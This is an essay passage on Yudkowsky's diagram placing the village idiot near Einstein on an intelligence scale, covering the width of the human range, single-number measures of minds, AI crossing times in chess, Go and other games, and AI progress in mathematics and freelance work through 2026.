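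On a normal curve, a one-in-a-million person stands about 4.75 standard deviations above the average. After the virus, the one-in-a-million person would stand only 3.75 above the old average, a level that about one person in 11,000 reached before. That person would have scored about 156 on the old IQ tests instead of 171. People would probably revere them just as much.

So the story is good evidence that people judge intelligence by rank, but it is no evidence that the lost standard deviation would leave physics unaffected. The old one-in-a-million level would now be 5.75 standard deviations above the average, or about one in 230 million. In a population the size of the world's in 2008, around thirty people would reach it instead of 6,700. Physics departments would still be full, but physicists might take much longer to discover general relativity.

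How one compares two numbers can also reverse the answer. Alexander uses the encephalization quotient, a measure of how large an animal's brain is relative to its body. It is about 0.5 for mice, 2.5 for chimps and 7.5 for humans.

| Gap | By ratio | By subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse to chimp | 5 times | 2.0 |
| Chimp to human | 3 times | 5.0 |

The gap between mouse and chimp is larger than the gap between chimp and human by ratio but smaller by subtraction. Nothing about the animals determines which comparison is correct.

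Alexander also cites a sample of 46 men whose brain volumes ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres, compared with 275 to 500 for chimps. He concludes that the gap between the largest and smallest human brains is about the same as the gap between the smallest human brain and a chimp's. The gap between humans is somewhat smaller, at 450 cubic centimetres against at least 550. It is much smaller by ratio, since the largest man's brain is 1.4 times the size of the smallest man's, which is at least 2.1 times the size of a chimp's. Brain volume is a poor guide to intelligence, and Alexander offers it only as a very rough proxy.

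### Why do people differ so much?

If human brains are so alike, it seems odd that people differ so much in what they can do. AI Impacts, a research project that studies the future of AI, collects evidence in *The range of human intelligence* that the human range is wide compared with the space below it. A 1957 study by the physicist William Shockley found that the most productive researchers in a laboratory often produced at least ten times as much as the least productive. In one year's Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for undergraduates, a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored 100. AI Impacts cautions that such gaps may come from learning or from skills other than intelligence, and it leaves aside how far the scale extends above humans. The Putnam scores also can't show how the human range compares with the space below it, because a mouse would score zero too.

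Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, thinks harmful mutations may explain why people differ in intelligence (*Making or breaking a thinking machine*, 2015). Every generation acquires new mutations, many of which make the brain work slightly worse. The population settles at a level where natural selection removes these mutations as fast as new ones appear, with some people carrying more damage than others. People would therefore differ in intelligence whether the human brain was easy or nearly impossible to improve, so their differences are little evidence of how easy it is to improve.

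Grace illustrates this with a yard full of rocket cars that look alike, though some go hundreds of miles an hour and others barely crawl. A slow rocket car with a broken fuel tank already contains almost all the design work of a fast one, so somebody can fix it in an afternoon. The first car anyone builds from scratch may be two centuries of work away from a rocket car. A man building his own car would therefore be wrong to infer, from the similarity of the slow and fast rocket cars, that his will soon race once it can crawl. Grace suggests that the smartest humans may likewise be "better instantiations of the same design". A dead person's brain also closely resembles a living one, yet AI did not quickly overtake living people after it surpassed dead ones.

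One reader objected that a dead brain lacks the electrical activity that matters most. Grace replied that this was her point, since brains can look alike and still differ in something important. The same reader wondered whether computers might also improve quickly by becoming better copies of a single design. She answered that engineers would first need to have a good design but only broken copies of it, which would be strange in a field that has had so much effort put into it.

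Her argument seriously weakens any inference from similar brains to easy progress in AI, but it doesn't weaken the claim that there is room above Einstein, and may even support it. If ordinary people are damaged copies of a better design, Einstein was one too, though less damaged. Alexander mentions the physicist Stephen Hsu's calculation that genetic engineering could in principle produce people 100 standard deviations above average. A toy model shows how to get such a number. Suppose 10,000 genetic variants each raise intelligence by the same small amount, and each person has an even chance of carrying each one. The average person carries 5,000 of them, with a standard deviation of 50, so someone with all 10,000 would be 100 standard deviations above average. (Alexander converts this to an IQ of "1000 or so", but at 15 points per standard deviation it comes to 1,600.) The effects surely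 wouldn't keep adding up so neatly, and an IQ that high has no real meaning.

Alexander is not satisfied with mutations as an explanation, because they don't show why the gap between an average person and Einstein should be large compared with the gap between a mouse and an average person. He suggests that humans are so far beyond other animals that even proportionally small differences among humans are huge. He imagines a "Zoological IQ" on which mice score 10, chimps 20, the village idiot 50, the average person 100 and Einstein 200. The village idiot is still far cleverer than a chimp, but most of the scale below Einstein lies within the human range. He compares this to whales, whose differences in size dwarf the difference between a bacterium and an elephant. The scores are invented, and Alexander presents the idea only as something he can't rule out, so it doesn't refute Yudkowsky's diagram,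 though the diagram doesn't account for it.

### Can one line rank minds at all?

All these scales assume that a single number can describe a mind. The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) reject this assumption in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are a great many possible goals and environments, and no neutral way to weight them. If one formula gives a system an intelligence of 3.56, another equally plausible formula will give it a very different score.

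A single number measures human intelligence tolerably well because of the correlations behind the g factor. Chilson and Schwitzgebel see no reason to expect the same pattern in machines. They expect AI to have "strange intelligence", with abilities far above humans at some tasks and below them at others. A ridiculous mistake by such a system doesn't prove that it is stupid, any more than optical illusions prove that people are. Nor does a high IQ score prove that it has the other abilities that go with such a score in a person.

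A 2025 LessWrong post, *Let’s stop making “Intelligence scale” graphs with humans and AI*, makes a similar case. Its author asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which could write computer code and speak dozens of languages, for a text of exactly 269 words and got 401. No human has ever had that combination of abilities. A commenter reported that OpenAI's o3, released the day after the post appeared, got the word count right. Another asked how many people could improvise a speech of exactly 269 words without counting.

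In the better reply in that discussion, a commenter granted that capabilities are uneven but expected AI to go from worse than humans at almost everything to better at almost everything in under five years, and thought a single line could show that well enough. The post's author still disagreed. Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt the commenter's premise, because they expect humans to keep some advantages for as long as human minds are built differently from AI.

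If the premise is true, though, the reply works. Suppose a person scores 5 on each of two tasks and an AI scores 9 and 2. With equal weights, the AI averages 5.5 and the person 5. If the second task counts three times as much as the first, the AI's average falls to 3.75, below the person's. A later AI that scores 20 and 6 is ahead whatever the weights. With many tasks, it could lose at a few and still be ahead, unless those few counted for nearly everything.

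The weights still determine how far ahead the later AI is, which could be anything from 1 point to 15. Yudkowsky's diagram has the same weakness. Hardly anyone disputes the order of mouse, chimp, village idiot and Einstein, but the small gap between the village idiot and Einstein depends on what is measured. For forecasting AI, AI Impacts is most interested in how hard it is to build a machine at each level, which has the advantage that the years of work provide a record of the difficulty.

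## How long does AI take to get from one to the other?

The scale in *My Childhood Role Model* has no dates, but Yudkowsky had already based a forecast on the same idea in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (Yudkowsky, 2006). He wrote the chapter a few months after Hofstadter objected to the diagram at Stanford, and it came out in 2008, the same year as the essays on Einstein. In it, he imagined AI creeping steadily up the scale past the mouse and the chimp, while people kept calling it dumb because it could not speak fluently or write scientific papers. It would then go from below the village idiot to above Einstein in a month or so. He doubted that events would follow exactly this course, mostly because he expected a self-improving AI to do more than creep.

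Late that year Hanson and Yudkowsky debated how suddenly AI would take off. Yudkowsky thought one AI would probably pull far ahead of everything else on a timescale of "weeks or hours rather than years or decades". Hanson, an economist, never accepted this. In a 2014 post quoted in RationalWiki's article *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, he still found it plausible that machines would eventually be better at nearly all mental tasks, but hard to believe that a single project with a tiny fraction of the world's resources could reach that level in weeks.

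The philosopher Nick Bostrom quoted Yudkowsky's village idiot passage in his book *Superintelligence* (2014) and drew his own version of the diagram. He thought building a machine as clever as the village idiot would almost certainly take longer than improving that machine until it was much cleverer than any human. In 2015 the blogger Tim Urban drew the idea as a comic for his site, Wait But Why. Urban plotted intelligence against time, which Yudkowsky's line didn't show. In the comic, an onlooker is still laughing at a robot's monkey tricks when the curve passes "dumb human" and Einstein. Alexander gave example dates in *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*. If AI reached mouse level in 2020 and chimp level in 2030, for all anyone knew it could match an average person on 1 January 2040 and Einstein on 2 January.

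The diagram shows distances, so estimating a date from it also requires a rate of progress. In 2023 a reader of the essay estimated that rate from OpenAI's language models, treating GPT-2 (2019) as roughly a chimp and GPT-4 (2023) as somewhat above the village idiot. If the gap from the village idiot to Einstein is a twentieth of the gap from the chimp to the village idiot, and the larger gap took four years, the smaller one should take about ten weeks. The reader thought AI was very unlikely to reach Einstein's level even within a year, and asked whether Yudkowsky had ever admitted the mistake.

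But the essay contains neither number. It measures distance by differences in brain design, and nobody knows whether the steps that were hard for evolution are also hard for engineers. It also doesn't say whether progress is steady. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, treats "returns on cognitive reinvestment" as a set of open questions. These are the further improvements an AI gets from using its intelligence to make itself more intelligent. AI could cross even a wide gap in weeks if the returns are high, or take decades to cross a narrow one if they are low. A slow crossing is therefore evidence against the forecast, but not against the claim that two brains are nearly alike in design.

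### Crossing times in games

The crossing time is the time between AI matching weak human performers and AI surpassing the best ones. AI Impacts (2020) estimated it for several tasks, mostly games.

| Game | Beginner level | Top level | Crossing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | about 49 years |
| English draughts | about 1956 | 1994 | about 38 years |
| Go | before 1987 | 2017 | over 30 years |
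| StarCraft | 1998 | 2018 | about 20 years |

Chess has the best measurements, because players have Elo ratings. A player who is *d* points ahead of an opponent can expect to score 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) per game, or about 0.91 with a lead of 400 points. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) starts with a program from 1957 at about 800 points, the level of a human beginner, though that figure comes from a graph with no stated source. It ends 49 years later with Rybka 1.2, which had 2,902 points in 2006, when the best human rating was 2,851. The span would still be forty years if it ended in 1997, when a computer beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, though winning one match doesn't show that a machine is stronger overall.

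By these figures, programs gained an average of about 43 points a year across the human range. From 2006 to 2020 the best programs rose from 2,902 to 3,558, or about 47 points a year. The ratings of humans and machines are only roughly comparable, but on this evidence chess programs improved at about the same pace across the human range as they did after passing the world champion.

The other dates are rougher. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) starts with a program that Arthur Samuel of IBM demonstrated on television. It ends with Chinook, which never beat the world champion, Marion Tinsley, but drew six games against him before cancer forced him to withdraw. *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (Korzekwa, 2020) relies on private conversations with programmers for its starting date. For the end date, it uses DeepMind's AlphaStar,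 which beat a professional ranked about thirteenth in that year's world circuit, a win that falls short of surpassing the best human. AlphaStar also looks less impressive if it cannot give commands faster than a person can.

In Go, the answer depends heavily on the starting point. Alexander recalls that in 1997 the best program won a prize for beating an eleven-year-old who had given it a head start of eleven stones. As late as September 2015 no program had beaten a professional in an even game, and in March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, by four games to one. So AI took about twenty years from needing a huge head start against a child, or six months from never having beaten a professional. Both figures are correct, but neither covers the whole human range. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, covers all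 of it, from human beginners to AlphaGo's 2017 win over the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, and gets more than thirty years.

Games are not quite a fair test of the diagram, though. The first complete chess program played about as well as a human beginner, so there are hardly any levels of chess skill below the human range. Alexander suggests that the worst human players may be nearly as bad as possible. If so, nearly all the work of building a chess champion lies between the village idiot and Einstein, because less intelligent animals such as mice don't play chess.

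The pattern looks much more like Yudkowsky's in object recognition, which mice, chimps and people can all do. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), computers took more than 14 years to classify photographs as well as an untrained person and only three more to match a trained one. But progress was slower on other visual tasks. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy*, systems that diagnose this eye disease from images started just below expert level and took about ten years to reach it. It seemed to Alexander in 2017 that self-driving cars had been stuck for a while between the worst human drivers and the best.

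AI did not cross the whole range in a month in any of these cases. AlphaGo came closest to a sudden jump, but it covered only the top of the range.

### Yudkowsky's concession

In 2025 the Twitter user julianboolean_ wrote that the biggest lesson of the last few years was that the chart with the tiny gap between village idiot and Einstein "was completely wrong". Yudkowsky replied that he had "underestimated this distance", partly out of youthful idealism. In his defence, he said that his peers had clearly bet against him on this question and lost, that the gap so far came to less than 7 percent of AI's 75-year history, and that AI had arguably reached the level of the village idiot only with GPT-4o or o1, which OpenAI released in 2024.

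Yudkowsky didn't say which bet he meant. It was probably his bet with the researcher Paul Christiano on whether AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. AI reached that standard in July 2025.

Seven percent of 75 years is a little over five years, which goes back to about 2020 and GPT-3. Counting from GPT-4o, only about a year had passed, or less than 2 percent. AI had not finished crossing the gap, so either percentage was bound to grow. Measuring in calendar years also favors the diagram, because companies put far more money, people and computing power into AI from 2020 to 2025 than in any earlier five years.

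Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organization Redwood Research, welcomed the reply. He had long considered the claim about the village idiot and Einstein the most obvious example of how Yudkowsky and his circle had been "super wrong" about AI, and he thought they had never publicly faced up to it. Adam Scholl was puzzled, because he took the essay's point to be that the differences in intelligence people are used to are a poor guide to how large such differences can get. He asked what recent evidence had changed that. Shlegeris agreed with Scholl and said he had been sloppy. He had read Yudkowsky as admitting a mistake about how long, hard or expensive it would be to get from one level to the next.

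Yudkowsky then told Shlegeris that he had nothing to take back. He said the mistake was about how long AI would take to get from "apparently a village idiot" to "apparently Einstein", and he hadn't thought either of them was talking about the vastness of the space above.

So he conceded that the forecast was wrong but still claimed that there is room above Einstein. He had already admitted in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that GPT-4 was staying in a "weird, near-human space" for longer than he had imagined. He thought he had made a predictable error, because an AI with every ability is easier to picture than one with only some.

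People in the discussion disagreed about whether a few years counts as slow. One wrote that even if the crossing took another ten years and two major theoretical breakthroughs, the curve would still look close to vertical. That is reasonable on the scale of history, but people at the time expected a faster crossing. A former employee of Yudkowsky's institute had understood him to mean that AI would go from almost useless for intellectual work to able to overpower humanity within days, weeks or months. Alexander illustrated such a takeoff with an AI that was as smart as a cow on 1 January and was building a ring around the sun by 1 February.

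### Why it took years

One explanation for AI's long stay near human level is that language models learn by imitating people. Thane Ruthenis, a participant in the 2025 discussion, pointed out that a single training run takes a model from random output to something like human ability in months. The internet has plenty of text by ordinary people to imitate, but little that would teach a model to think like the very best people. To go further, researchers have to find each improvement themselves. On this account the delay comes from the training material, and a different kind of AI might still cross the range in one go.

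Another participant thought that models make up for weaker reasoning with knowledge. They have read so much, including so many worked solutions, that they can compete with people. If extra knowledge improves performance less than extra intelligence would, models that rely on knowledge will move through the human range slowly. As evidence, the participant said that a person who plays a thousand games of chess or Go improves far more than a program does. But hardly anyone has tried to build programs that learn from few games, because a program can play millions against itself at almost no cost. Game-playing networks are also perhaps a hundred times smaller than language models, and larger networks generally need less data to learn the same thing.

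Chess suggests a simpler reason, which is that an AI's abilities are uneven. Programs were better than any human at short tactical sequences long before they could beat the best players, because they could not match those players' long-term planning. A program far below human level gets most of its results from what it does best, but against experts its results depend mostly on its weaknesses. Its progress can therefore seem to slow near the top even while all its abilities improve at the same rate.

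There may not have been a slowdown to explain. Ryan Greenblatt, a colleague of Shlegeris, objected that performance had kept rising steadily as developers used more computing power. He said that the time horizon, the length of task an AI can complete, measured in hours of human work, had grown at least as fast after GPT-4 as before. Ruthenis replied that he was comparing progress within one training run to progress from one model to the next. A third participant thought the two men agreed on the facts but were looking at different spans of time.

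Greenblatt's evidence is strong against the idea that AI stalls when it has no more clever people to imitate, but it doesn't support the original forecast. If progress was steady and AI still spent years within the human range, then that range is wide, measured by the work needed to cross it.

### The record to late 2026

Since that exchange, AI has come much closer to the top of the range, and in mathematics it has probably passed it. In July 2025, the research group Epoch AI launched Tier 4, the hardest part of its FrontierMath problem set. The best score then was about 5 percent. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, September 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a revised version of Tier 4 and solved the last problem that no AI had yet solved.

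The same month, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each. It proves that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, September 2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours, or at most a century of work by one agent. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, and OpenAI denies having seen that work. There are signs that AI can also find elegant ideas. Earlier in 2026, GPT-5.4 Pro solved one of Paul Erdős's problems, and Jared Lichtman, an expert on that problem, judged the proof worthy of "The Book", Erdős's imaginary collection of perfect proofs.

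In 2020, GPT-3 usually multiplied two-digit numbers incorrectly, so AI took about six years to go from the level of a struggling schoolchild to solving a problem that had defeated the best mathematicians. Counting from GPT-4o, Yudkowsky's village idiot, it took 28 months. That is many times longer than a month, but still a small fraction of the time AI took to make the equivalent progress in chess.

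In paid freelance work, by contrast, AI has not yet crossed the range, and nobody can say how long that will take. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025), which introduced the benchmark, found that the best agent did so on 2.5 percent of projects. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reports 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2. That is rapid progress, but the best agent still fails on most projects. GPT-6 Astra, which had nearly finished Tier 4, scored only about 21 percent.

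Mathematics probably went faster than chess because language models entered it when computing power was already plentiful, while chess programs began in 1957 and had to wait for fast computers. It may also have helped that a computer can check a proof, which lets a model practise without a human teacher, but chess has the same advantage and took half a century. If computing power is the reason, fields that AI enters later should have shorter crossing times. The games roughly fit this pattern, though there are only four of them.

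Einstein found out what laws nature obeys, and none of these results does that. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has proposed a more direct test, which is to give a model only what people knew before general relativity and see whether it finds the theory. The difficulty would depend heavily on the cutoff date. A model trained on text up to 1907 would have to do nearly everything Einstein did, but text up to 1914 would include the *Entwurf*, which the model would only need to correct. A failure would also be hard to interpret, because far less text survives from before 1915 than today's models learn from, and the model might fail because it had too little training data.
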